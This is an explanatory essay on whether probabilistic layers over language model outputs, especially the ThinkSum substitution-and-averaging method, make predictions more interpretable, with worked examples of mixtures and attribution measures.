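# Does a probabilistic layer over a language model's outputs make its predictions more interpretable?

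## Completions, probabilities and layers built on top of them

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to each thing that could come next. The text a user supplies is the prompt, and the continuation that the model produces or scores is the completion. Most people ask a model a question once and read the completion, but a program can also call the model many times with different versions of the question and combine the results into one answer using an explicit formula. A calculation of this kind, which runs outside the model, is a probabilistic layer. Its appeal is partly accuracy and partly that it leaves a record, which a person can go through afterwards to see where the answer came from.

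### From the next token to a whole answer

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) explains the usual way to make them, which is to start from single characters and repeatedly merge the most frequent pair of neighbours in a large body of text into a new token. This expands an alphabet of about a hundred characters into a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most common words are a single token and rarer ones take several. At each position in a text, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities add up to one and depend on all the preceding text.

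A whole answer gets its probability by multiplication. If x is the prompt and the answer y consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, then

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If a model's vocabulary splits "Edinburgh" into "Edin" and "burgh", the probability that it completes "The capital of Scotland is" with "Edinburgh" is the product of two token probabilities. With invented values of 0.90 for "Edin" and 0.99 for "burgh" after it, the product is about 0.89. Software usually works with the logarithms of token probabilities, called "logprobs", which turn the product into a sum. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives both forms.

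The resulting probability applies to one exact wording. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, point out that a model might answer the question about Scotland's capital with "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh." or with "It is Edinburgh." The two strings mean the same thing and split the probability between them, and the longer one tends to score lower because each extra token multiplies in another factor below one. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) notes that most models define probabilities over sequences of tokens, not characters, so strictly the number applies to a token sequence rather than to the text it spells. Finding the probability of an answer in the ordinary sense requires deciding which strings count as that answer and adding up their probabilities.

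### Scoring, sampling and asking

There are three common ways to get a probability out of a model, and they do not measure the same thing.

In scoring, the researcher supplies the answer and reads off the probability the model gives it, without having the model generate any text. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) illustrates this with a test of English grammar that compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". With a fixed list of candidate answers, the researcher can divide each answer's probability by the total so that the results add up to one.

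In sampling, the model draws each token of an answer at random according to its probabilities, and the researcher repeats this and counts how often each answer appears. A setting called temperature controls how often the model draws less probable tokens. At the neutral setting, the share of samples giving each answer should approach that answer's score as the number of samples grows, but slowly. With 100 samples, the standard error on a probability near one half is still about five percentage points.

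The third way is to ask the model in words, for example "How likely is it, in percent, that …?" The model writes the number as text, so the reply is another completion.

The probability a model gives a token can be far from the odds it would state for the event the token describes. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, told GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to flip a coin and respond only with the result. Both models gave the token "heads" a probability of practically 1.0. Adding the word "fair" to the instruction lowered it to 0.999 for GPT-4.1 and 0.998 for DeepSeek-Chat. Yet both models could state the correct odds for such scenarios in conversation. The 0.999 is the correct probability for what the model is about to write, and is misleading only when someone reads it as the model's estimate of how coins land.

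Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same gap with repeated calls. When their prompt specified a 70/30 split between two options, A and B, GPT-4o chose A in all 200 calls. Asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it gave 70 and 30, but the prompt already contained those proportions. In a harder test, on 100 questions from American opinion surveys, the model had to supply the proportions itself. They measured error by total variation distance, where 0 is a perfect match with the real survey results and 1 is no overlap. A single request for the distribution gave an error of 0.22, while pooling the answers of 100 simulated respondents gave 0.46. They attribute much of the problem to the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. On five simple target distributions, the raw version of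 Qwen2.5-7B was off by 0.20 on average and the assistant version by 0.54.

Scoring and sampling agree fairly well. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) had eight models write long lists of numbers according to a given distribution. The token probabilities, averaged over the list, differed from the frequencies in the finished list by no more than about 0.04 per number, even where both were far from the distribution specified in the prompt. The evidence on stated probabilities is mixed. Hu and Levy, testing models that are now old, found that answers to questions about the next word did not match the directly measured probabilities, and that the match got worse the less the question resembled plain prediction. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) tested hard science questions and found comparable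 trends from stated and token-level probabilities in Llama-3.3-70B, and moderate offsets between the two in GPT-5.2, though it checked GPT-5.2 on only 30 questions. It seems safest to treat a stated probability as a separate quantity that may or may not track the others.

The provider determines which of these a researcher can use. Scoring needs token probabilities, and companies have been withdrawing them. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an interface that returned the log probability (logprob) of each token the model wrote, plus those of a few likely alternatives. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), OpenAI cut the number of alternatives from 20 in GPT-4o to 5 in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini stopped returning logprobs with version 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude never returned them. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026)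 reports that the provider's interface to Astra, a frontier model, returned an error in response to a request for logprobs.

Models with downloadable weights still allow full scoring. For closed models, *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) names prompting and repeated sampling as the fallbacks, which require many calls where scoring needs a single pass. Repeating a prompt may also reveal little. When Jang and colleagues put the same survey question to the same simulated respondent 50 times, 57% of the question-respondent pairs they tested gave an identical answer every time. A method that needs a spread of answers may therefore have to get it by changing the prompt.

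### Summing over what is unknown

Suppose a neighbour sends the message "There is a bat in the garage", and the question is whether to leave the garage door open. The word "bat" has two meanings. If it is the animal, "yes" is a good answer, with a probability of say 0.9. If it is the wooden kind, "yes" has a probability of only 0.1. Nothing in the message settles which is meant, but the wooden kind is a little more common in garages, so give it 0.6 and the animal 0.4. The overall probability of "yes" is then

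0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42

Statisticians have names for each part of this. The meaning of "bat" is a latent variable: a quantity that affects the answer but that nobody observes. The weighted average is a mixture, and the two cases are its components. Adding up over all values of the latent variable, so that it drops out of the result, is marginalising. With z for the latent variable, the general formula is

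p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

We can also work backwards from the answer to the meaning. If the answer is "yes", the animal reading accounts for 0.36 of the total 0.42, so the probability that the animal was meant is 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86. This is the posterior probability of the animal reading, up from 0.4 before the answer was known.

The formula is a theorem if the values of z are mutually exclusive and cover every case, and if all the numbers come from one consistent set of probabilities. Nothing guarantees that last condition when the numbers come from separate calls to a language model.

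Summing over hidden structure is much older than today's models. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* applies it to grammar. A sentence can have more than one grammatical analysis, and its probability is the sum over all of them. Large language models changed what the hidden structure z can be. *Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lets it be any piece of text. A question leads to a written "thought", the thought leads to an answer, and the probability of the answer is a sum over all possible thoughts. That sum has far too many terms to compute. One shortcut is to keep only the most probable thought. Another, called self-consistency, is to sample a number of thoughts with their answers and take the most common answer.

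In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026), z is a computer program. The method shows a language model some inputs and outputs, samples programs that might connect them, and uses the weighted set as an approximate posterior. Wording is a problem here too, because the model may give different probabilities to two pieces of source code that do exactly the same thing. The probability of one piece of source code therefore can't be taken as the probability of the program it expresses.

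### What is inside the model and what is outside

A layer for the garage question could be a short script that replaces "bat" with "flying bat" in one prompt and with "baseball bat" in another. The script calls the model on each prompt and records the probability of "yes". It gets the weights 0.4 and 0.6 from a third call, or its designer sets them by hand. It then calculates the weighted average of the two probabilities.

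The model produces the result of each call, while the choice of prompts, the recorded results, the weights and the formula are outside the model. Anyone with the record can redo the outside calculation by hand or change it. For example, using equal weights instead of 0.4 and 0.6 moves the answer from 0.42 to 0.50 without changing the model. The record does not show how the model arrived at 0.9 for the flying bat.

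For the boundary to be clean, only recorded text and numbers can cross it. Normally, each call receives the text of earlier messages and processes it afresh. *Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography* (2025) describes how a system can save time by keeping the model's internal encoding of those messages and passing that along instead. The encoding may carry information about earlier messages that is not in the text, so someone reading the text may not have all the information the later call had.

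A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Like the record of a layer, it shows the reader intermediate steps, but the model itself also carries out the last step. Asked about the garage, the model might write that a bat in a garage is probably an animal, and then write "yes". That "yes" comes from further passes through the same network, with the reasoning as part of the input. No formula outside the model connects the two, and whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it states what actually produced the answer, is an open question in each case. *ThinkSum* (Ozturkler, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which describes a method that averages over words substituted into the question, makes the same distinction: the method's final step is a calculation on the model's outputs, while chain-of-thought methods leave that step to the model.

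Some methods fall in between. Self-consistency samples many chains of thought and takes a vote on their final answers. The vote happens outside the model, so it is a probabilistic layer, though a minimal one. Its components are whole passages of free text, and the record of the vote shows little more than how many passages ended in each answer.

Probabilistic layers also differ from tools that read a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it processes text. Researchers use those tools to look for causes inside a single call to the model, about which a layer gives no information. The tools also require access to the model's internal states, which outsiders rarely have. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that no provider of frontier models exposes these states through its interface. A layer needs only the ordinary outputs, so a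 user can build one on a closed model.

Ozturkler and colleagues wrote that ThinkSum "yields more interpretable predictions" because the inference takes place outside the calls to the model. A probabilistic layer does leave more on record than a single completion. But can a person learn from that record, better than from one completion, why this particular answer came out?

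## How ThinkSum answers by averaging over substitutions

ThinkSum is a probabilistic layer with two stages. The Think stage calls the language model, and the Sum stage uses a formula to turn the results into an answer. Ozturkler and colleagues developed the method in 2022 for tasks on which the models of the time mostly did much worse than people. They took the tasks from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models.

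### The "binne bam" example

One kind of BIG-bench question defines two invented words and asks what they mean together. In the example that introduces ThinkSum, a "binne" is a furry four-legged animal and a "bam" is a simple dwelling. GPT-2 XL, which was already old and small in 2022, has to complete "A binne bam is a place for" with people, animals, birds or researchers. The right answer is animals.

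Direct prompting gives the wrong answer. After the definitions and the unfinished sentence, GPT-2 XL puts 55% on people and 44% on animals, counting only the four options. ThinkSum takes four steps instead:

1. A prompt gives a model the definition of each invented word and asks for examples. For "binne" the list is cat, mink, ferret, guinea pig and rabbit. For "bam" it is hut, cabin, cottage, shelter and shack. The larger GPT-3 wrote these lists.
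2. The program substitutes every pair of examples into the sentence, which produces "A cat cottage is a place for", "A rabbit cabin is a place for" and so on. Five words for each slot make 25 variants.
3. GPT-2 XL scores the four answers after each variant.
4. The program averages the 25 probabilities of each answer, then rescales the four averages so that they add up to 100%.

The result is 65% for animals and 34% for people. In the previous section's terms, this is a mixture with 25 components, and the latent variable is the pair of real words substituted for "binne bam".

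The example words alone might explain the improvement, regardless of how the program uses them. To check this, Ozturkler and colleagues also put the two lists into the prompt as extra context and scored the four answers once. This moved the figures only to 51% for people and 48% for animals. They attribute the result to recency bias, the tendency of small models to give too much weight to the end of a prompt. The list of dwellings came last, and dwellings suggest people. Swapping the lists would test that explanation, but the example shows only one order.

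The order of averaging and rescaling in step 4 can change the answer. In an invented example with two variants and two answers, the model gives "animals" a probability of 0.020 and "people" 0.010 after "A rabbit cabin is a place for". After "A cat cottage is a place for", it gives them 0.001 and 0.004. ThinkSum averages first, which yields 0.0105 for "animals" and 0.0070 for "people", so "animals" ranks first with 60% after rescaling. If the program rescaled each variant first, "animals" would get 67% in one and 20% in the other, for an average of 43%, and "people" would rank first. Averaging the raw probabilities gives more weight to variants after which the listed answers are more likely. Someone checking the record needs to know which calculation the program made.

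### Dividing by the unsubstituted sentence

The method that Ozturkler and colleagues ran on the benchmark has one more operation than the example. The real answer options are whole sentences, such as "Binne bams are for pets" and "Binne bams are places where people live". Call the two lists of example words S₁ and S₂, and write s_j⟨w₁, w₂⟩ for option j with the example words w₁ and w₂ in place of the invented ones. The score of option j is then

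score(s_j) = [ 1 / (|S₁| × |S₂|) × Σ p(s_j⟨w₁, w₂⟩) ] / p(s_j)

The sum runs over every pair of example words. The numerator is the earlier average, and the denominator is the probability of the same sentence with the invented words left in. ThinkSum's answer is the option with the highest score.

The division corrects for sentences that are probable just because their wording is common. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with the question "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but the model gives much of the probability to "bathtub", which is correct but not on the list. "Whirlpool bath" gets little of the remaining probability because the phrase is rare, so a wrong option with more common wording can score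 higher.

Their remedy is to divide the probability of each answer by its probability after a short neutral text. For the prompt "The bar closed because", the neutral text is just "because":

score(y) = p(y | "The bar closed because") / p(y | "because")

The ratio p(y | x) / p(y) measures how much more probable the question x makes the answer y. By Bayes' rule, it equals p(x | y) / p(x), and p(x) is the same for every option. In theory, then, ranking the options by this ratio gives the same result as reversing the order and ranking them by p(x | y), how probable each answer makes the question. In the reversed order, the model scores the same string after every option, so differences in the options' wording matter much less. Holtzman and colleagues checked this with GPT-3 on two equally good reasons for a bar to close. "It was 3 AM" had a log probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about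 −20. When they reversed the order, the closing of the bar had a log probability of about −12 after either reason.

The correction often, but not always, improves accuracy. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. On the easy part of ARC, another science test, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that the right answers there tend to be stock phrases. If so, common wording helps identify the right answer, and the division removes that information.

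ThinkSum's version of the correction keeps the sentence and removes only the example words. The score therefore measures how many times more probable a sentence became when real words replaced the invented ones. Because the score is a ratio rather than a probability, an option can win without being the most probable in any variant. Suppose "are for pets" averages 2 in a million with real words and 0.5 in a million with the invented ones, while "are places where people live" averages 6 and 3. The pets option wins with a score of 4 against 2, but a reader who looked only at the substituted variants would expect it to lose, because the other option is three times as probable there.

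Another complication is that the numerator, as written, scores the whole sentence, including the substituted words. "Cat shelter" is an ordinary English phrase and "mink shack" is not, so sentences about cat shelters start with a large advantage. Although the formula gives all pairs equal weight, a few familiar phrases could supply most of the total.

### Products, and two hidden classes

Averaging suits a question where any one of the substitutions might be the right reading. For tasks that need an answer that fits all of them, ThinkSum multiplies the probabilities instead. Suppose one answer has probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01 across three prompts and another has 0.2 in each. The first has the higher average (0.34 against 0.20), but the second has the higher product (0.008 against 0.0025) because the 0.01 pulls the first answer's product down.

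Each question in the BIG-bench task "novel concepts" lists things such as bumble bees, 01010101 and race cars, and the model must choose the statement that is true of them all. ThinkSum substitutes each item into each statement, divides the probability of the result by the probability of the statement without the substitution, and multiplies these ratios across items. A statement that fits two items well and the third badly should score lower than one that fits all three well.

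"Odd one out" asks which word in a set does not belong, for example among glass, head, arm, leg, hand and foot. For every pair of words, the program measures how probable one is after a prompt that starts a list with the other:

P_ij = p(w_j | "List of words: w_i,")

ThinkSum multiplies the values in each row and chooses the word with the smallest product. "Glass" should have the smallest product because few body parts are likely to follow it in a list. The resulting table shows how likely one word is to follow another, but contains no facts about glass or arms.

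Ozturkler and colleagues also tried versions of the task built on facts. The model writes differences between pairs of words, in sentences like "Glass is transparent" and "Hand has 5 fingers". The program turns each sentence into a template, puts every word from the set into it and scores each result. One way to use these scores is a vote, in which the program finds the word that fits each fact worst and answers with the word that comes up most often.

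The other way is a latent class model. It assumes that every pairing of a word i with a fact f comes from one of two hidden classes, c = 0 or c = 1, and that within a class words and facts are independent:

P(i, f) = Σ_c P(c) × P(i | c) × P(f | c)

The left side is the table of scores from the language model. The program has to find the three quantities on the right, which it does by expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between two steps. Given a provisional guess at the classes, the first step calculates how probable it is that each pairing came from each class:

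Q(c | i, f) ∝ P(c) × P(i | c) × P(f | c)

The second step uses these probabilities as weights to re-estimate the classes. For the words,

P(i | c) ∝ Σ_f P(i, f) × Q(c | i, f)

with matching updates for the facts and for the overall size of each class. Ozturkler and colleagues ran 200 rounds, more than enough for the values to settle. The program then scores each word by the probability that it belongs to one class while all the other words belong to the other:

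S_i = Σ_{c, c′≠c} P(i | c) P(c) × Π_{m≠i} P(m | c′) P(c′)

If this works well on the example, one class contains the body parts and facts that are true of them, and the other contains glass and its transparency. A reader then has something like a reason for the choice. The procedure doesn't name the classes, so the reader has to work out what each one means from its most probable facts.

### Results on the models of 2022

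The comparison with chain of thought covered five tasks. It used the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, a later version trained to follow instructions. Scores are the share of questions answered correctly. The direct column gives GPT-3's best result with zero to three worked examples in the prompt.

| Task | GPT-3, direct | GPT-3, ThinkSum | GPT-3, chain of thought | text-davinci-002, ThinkSum | text-davinci-002, chain of thought |
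|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Phrase relatedness | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Logical deduction, five objects | 0.32 | not run | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Known unknowns | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Invented words | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

The last row is the task from the binne bam example. It probably has only 14 questions, because every score that Ozturkler and colleagues report for it is a multiple of one fourteenth. TensorFlow's catalogue of BIG-bench lists 103 questions for the parent task, "conceptual combinations", without a count for each type. A prompt template in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) lists six types, including invented words, so 14 questions for this type is plausible. If that is the count, ThinkSum with text-davinci-002 got 10 questions right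 and chain of thought got 9. The standard error on a score of 10 out of 14 is about 12 percentage points, so a lead of one question is too small to show that ThinkSum is better. The gain over direct prompting with GPT-3, from 4 right to 9, is more convincing.

GPT-2 XL, the model in the example, scored 0.29 on this task with ThinkSum, or 4 out of 14. Guessing among four options would get 3.5 on average. The example is a favourable case for a model that ThinkSum did not otherwise help on this task. The benchmark runs also used two example words per invented word rather than the five in the example, so the mixture had 4 components instead of 25.

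The results on other tasks are stronger. On logical deduction, ThinkSum beat chain of thought by 38 points over 500 problems, a gap far too large to be explained by chance. On odd one out, its score stayed close to the human average of 0.80 across a wide range of model sizes, and even with GPT-2 XL it reached 0.71. ThinkSum also beat a control that put extra information from the model into a single prompt, by 0.84 to 0.71 on odd one out and by 0.77 to 0.50 on logical deduction. But Ozturkler and colleagues tried only one prompt format each for chain of thought and ThinkSum, and they warn that the format can have a large and unpredictable effect. Chain of thought might have done better with more work on the prompts.

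Much of the improvement has little to do with averaging. The phrase relatedness task is to choose which of several phrases is closest to a given one. ThinkSum scores the given phrase after each option, which reverses the order used in the bar example, and picks the option with the highest score. On a task of matching comments to lines of code, reversing the order accounted for all but 1% of the improvement over direct prompting, and multiplying the scores over six ways of indenting the code accounted for the rest. On a task of choosing which of two Russian statements is true, averaging over ten English translations of each statement gave a result only 2% higher than using a single translation.

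ThinkSum required a modest amount of computation. The binne bam calculation takes 100 scores, one for each pairing of 25 variants with four answers, and the program can request them in parallel. The benchmark runs used two example words, which required 16 scores plus 4 for the denominators. On phrase relatedness, ThinkSum was 23% faster than a chain-of-thought approach with five generated facts. Ozturkler and colleagues acknowledge that the computation increases with the number of objects and that someone has to choose the operations for every new task. They also note that they tested mainly two models, and suggest trying newer ones.

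### What is left of the accuracy case

Newer models have removed most of the reason to use ThinkSum for accuracy on these tasks. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) reports that the best models had reached near-perfect scores on many tasks in BIG-bench Hard, a set of BIG-bench tasks that earlier models did badly on. It replaced every task in the set with a harder version. The set includes logical deduction, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. With the stronger model, ThinkSum had its largest lead over chain of thought on that task.

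BIG-bench Hard does not include the invented words or odd one out tasks, so for those the conclusion is an inference. It seems a safe one, because models that can order objects from a list of clues, and do much harder things, probably don't need help to see that a dwelling for furry creatures is for animals.

The original method is also harder to run than it was in 2022, because most leading closed models no longer allow the scoring it depends on.

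A probabilistic layer could still improve accuracy on some task that is hard for current models, but the 2022 scores aren't evidence of that. The remaining case for ThinkSum is mostly interpretability, the other benefit its abstract lists.

### The evidence for interpretability

Ozturkler and colleagues base their argument for interpretability on the method's short, readable queries and its final step outside the model. The abstract of the paper's first version introduced the claim with "We argue", which the version published at the ACL conference in 2023 changed to "Our results suggest". The experiments cannot fully support the new wording, because Ozturkler and colleagues measured accuracy but not interpretability. They did not test what people learn from seeing the record of a prediction, or whether the record helps anyone predict the method's answer to a slightly different question.

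Some of ThinkSum's accuracy results bear on the claim because they show how a more readable method affects accuracy. On odd one out, the latent class model's choices are arguably the easiest to explain, since it groups words with facts. With text-davinci-002 it scored 0.67, against 0.84 for the plain version, which only measures how words follow each other in lists. With the older text-davinci-001, the latent class model did better, scoring 0.77 against 0.74. Two models are too few to say which result is typical, but the best score in the table came from the plain version, which gives no reasons for its choices.

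The gains from reversing the order don't support the interpretability claim either. On phrase relatedness, the record contains one probability for each option, which direct scoring of a multiple-choice question also gives. ThinkSum's probabilities may be a better guide to the right answer, but they come with no more explanation.

The best support in the paper comes from logical deduction, and Ozturkler and colleagues present it as a discussion of errors. In one problem there are five books on a shelf. The yellow book is to the right of the purple one, the black book is to the left of the purple one, the black book is third from the left and the brown book is leftmost. The model translates each clue into a formula:

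yellow > purple, black < purple, black = 3, brown = 1

The program then tries assignments of positions to books. For each one, it fills in the numbers, uses the model to estimate the probability that statements such as "4<5" are true, and multiplies the results. It adds these products over all assignments to get the probability of each candidate answer. There are 3,125 assignments if books may share a position and 120 if they may not. Only one arrangement satisfies the clues: brown, gray, black, purple, yellow. Ozturkler and colleagues point out that ordinary code could check the inequalities in place of the model. Everything after the translation would then be a calculation that a reader could fully verify.

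The model kept numbering the positions from the left but translating "left of" as ">". In the book problem, this would require purple to be below 3 and yellow to be below purple. That would put purple at 2 and yellow at 1, where the brown book already is. A reader can find the mistake by comparing the four formulas with the four clues. Ozturkler and colleagues proposed fixing it inside the layer by adding a latent variable for whether the inequalities are reversed and summing over both cases.

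This record shows why an answer went wrong because its intermediate steps have a definite meaning, so a reader can compare a clue with its formula and judge whether the translation is right. The steps in the binne bam calculation can't be checked this way. "A mink shelter is a place for" is neither a correct nor an incorrect reading of the question, and it contributes a set of four probabilities to the answer. The published example doesn't print those probabilities for any of the 25 variants. It gives the two word lists, a few of the substituted sentences and the final percentages, so a reader can't tell whether the variants generally favoured animals or a few of them decided the answer.

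## What a mixture tells a reader about its answer

A record of every variant's probabilities would show how a mixture reached its answer. Whether that makes the prediction "more interpretable" depends on the definition, which Ozturkler and colleagues do not give. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers use "interpretability" for several distinct ideas, and argued that any claim about it should rest on a specific definition.

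Ozturkler and colleagues do give a reason for their claim, which is that the inference takes place outside the calls to the model. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The answer follows by a stated formula from recorded quantities.
2. Each quantity means what its label says.
3. The account concerns the answer that the reader wanted explained.
4. A single completion offers no equally good account.
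5. People can use the account.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. A script can do correct arithmetic on numbers with misleading labels. Even an accurate account of the layer's answer does little to help someone who wants to know why the model gives a different answer when asked directly. The fourth premise is needed because "more interpretable" is a comparison, and the fifth because an account is useless if nobody can follow it. Most of these premises have to be tested by experiment, but a small worked example largely settles the first.

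### A mixture small enough to work by hand

Suppose the binne bam question has only two substitutions for each invented word: cat and rabbit for "binne", and cottage and hut for "bam". This makes four variants of the unfinished sentence, starting with "A cat cottage is a place for". The model's probabilities, which are invented, are as follows:

| Variant | "animals" | "people" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat cottage | 0.30 | 0.60 |
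| Cat hut | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Rabbit cottage | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Rabbit hut | 0.85 | 0.10 |

With equal weights, the mixture gives

animals: 0.25 × (0.30 + 0.55 + 0.70 + 0.85) = 0.60

people: 0.25 × (0.60 + 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.10) = 0.3125

The remaining 0.0875 belongs to other continuations. "Animals" wins with a lead of 0.2875.

Lipton's strictest sense of transparency is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. The layer alone is simulatable, because a reader can easily work through its two lines of arithmetic. The whole system also includes four calls to the model, and it is not simulatable because nobody can work through the network that produced the 0.30.

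Lipton calls a system decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The weight of 0.25 means that each variant counts for a quarter of the result. The 0.30 is the probability that the model continues "A cat cottage is a place for" with "animals". To say that it measures how well cat cottages suit animals is a much stronger claim, which depends on what happens inside the call. Lipton also warns that parameters that look intuitive can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, vaccination may seem to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the model also includes indicators such as old age.

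The third sense, algorithmic transparency, originally concerned learning. Lipton's example is a linear model, for which one can prove that training will reach a unique solution. A plain average meets this standard trivially because it involves no learning. The latent class model that ThinkSum uses for the odd-one-out task does not meet it, because expectation-maximisation can settle on different classes depending on its starting guesses. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) is an example of recent work that uses the term more loosely, applying it to any model whose mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. The probabilistic layer fits that definition, but the calls to the language model do not.

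These three senses describe a system, but we can also judge interpretability by the explanations people give of it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations, which reflect the system's real process, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. They warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. They also expect that no explanation method will be strictly faithful, since an explanation approximates the real process and loses information, so they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness.

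Unlike most explanations, the complete record of a mixture gives the exact arithmetic, but few readers want all of it. They want a short reason, which leaves things out. Someone might explain the answer by saying that animals often live in huts. This is plausible, but a reader can test it against the record. Without the two hut variants, "animals" still leads "people" by an average of 0.50 to 0.40, so the answer did not depend on huts.

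### Shares of the answer and shares of the lead

The 0.60 is a sum of four terms, so each variant supplied a definite share of it. The usual name for this share is the component's responsibility, a term that *Combinatorial Modelling and Learning with Prediction Markets* (2012), for example, uses for mixtures of bell curves. For component i with weight w_i, it is

r_i = w_i × p_i(animals) / Σ_k w_k × p_k(animals)

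The same calculation that gave 0.86 for the animal reading of "bat" gives 0.125 for cat cottage, 0.229 for cat hut, 0.292 for rabbit cottage and 0.354 for rabbit hut.

After "cat cottage", the model gives "people" twice the probability of "animals". The responsibility of 12.5% can easily be misread as modest support for "animals", because it leaves out the competing answer, which is usually what people care about. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, reports that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) applies this to models and adds that an explanation should name the alternative it addresses, because readers may have a different one in mind.

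To explain why the answer was "animals" rather than "people", we can divide up the lead instead:

m_i = w_i × [p_i(animals) − p_i(people)]

The contributions are −0.075 for cat cottage, 0.05 for cat hut, 0.125 for rabbit cottage and 0.1875 for rabbit hut. They add up to the lead of 0.2875, and the negative value means that cat cottage counted against the answer. The sign can change when the answer is compared with a different alternative. After "cat cottage", the model gives a total probability of 0.10 to everything other than "animals" and "people". Cat cottage counts in favour of "animals" over those other continuations, with a contribution of 0.05.

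In an average with fixed weights, the components contribute to the lead independently of each other. If the probabilities after "cat hut" had been different, the other three contributions would have stayed the same. Most explanations of a neural network lack this property. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a heat map, which marks the parts of an input that mattered most, assumes that the parts contribute independently, an assumption they do not endorse. Responsibilities are not independent either, because each is a share of a total that changes when any component changes.

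### Taking variants away

A share of the lead does not show whether the answer would have been different without a given variant. That requires a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) define in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* as a statement that a result came about because certain variables had certain values, and would have been different with other values. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 was refused but would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

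The simplest counterfactual for a mixture is to leave out one component, share its weight among the rest and recalculate. Of the four variants, removing rabbit hut shrinks the lead the most, but "animals" still leads by 0.517 to 0.383. No single variant was therefore necessary for the answer, although rabbit hut supplied about two thirds of the lead.

Removing "rabbit" changes the answer. Only the two cat variants are left, and "people" wins by 0.475 to 0.425. Removing any of the other three words does not change the answer. A reader can therefore tell from the record that the answer was "animals" because "rabbit" was on the list.

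Elections have the same structure. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* discusses a candidate who wins by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference, but it would be odd to conclude that no voter contributed to the result. The paper defines a vote's "degree of responsibility" as 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of other votes that would have to change before the result depended on that vote. At 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one more switch decided the election, so each voter gets 1/6. In the mixture, the answer would depend on rabbit cottage if rabbit hut were already gone, and vice versa, so each gets 1/2. "Responsibility" in this sense is not a share of probability.

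The Shapley value, from game theory, is another way to deal with redundancy. To calculate it, we add the components one at a time in every possible order and average the change each one makes. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) compares it with leave-one-out for valuing training data. If at least two examples cover each part of a task, removing any single example does no harm, so leave-one-out gives every example a value of zero. The Shapley value splits the credit equally among the examples that cover the same part.

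For the mixture, count 1 whenever "animals" is ahead and 0 otherwise, including at the start when there are no components. The four measures then come out as follows:

| Variant | Responsibility for "animals" | Contribution to the lead | Lead without this variant | Shapley value for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat cottage | 0.125 | −0.075 | 0.483 | −0.083 |
| Cat hut | 0.229 | 0.050 | 0.317 | 0.250 |
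| Rabbit cottage | 0.292 | 0.125 | 0.217 | 0.417 |
| Rabbit hut | 0.354 | 0.1875 | 0.133 | 0.417 |

All four columns are correct, but they differ on whether cat cottage helped and whether rabbit hut mattered more than rabbit cottage. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every such method makes assumptions. They write that when two methods give different results, "which one is correct?" is usually the wrong question, because the methods calculate different quantities. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

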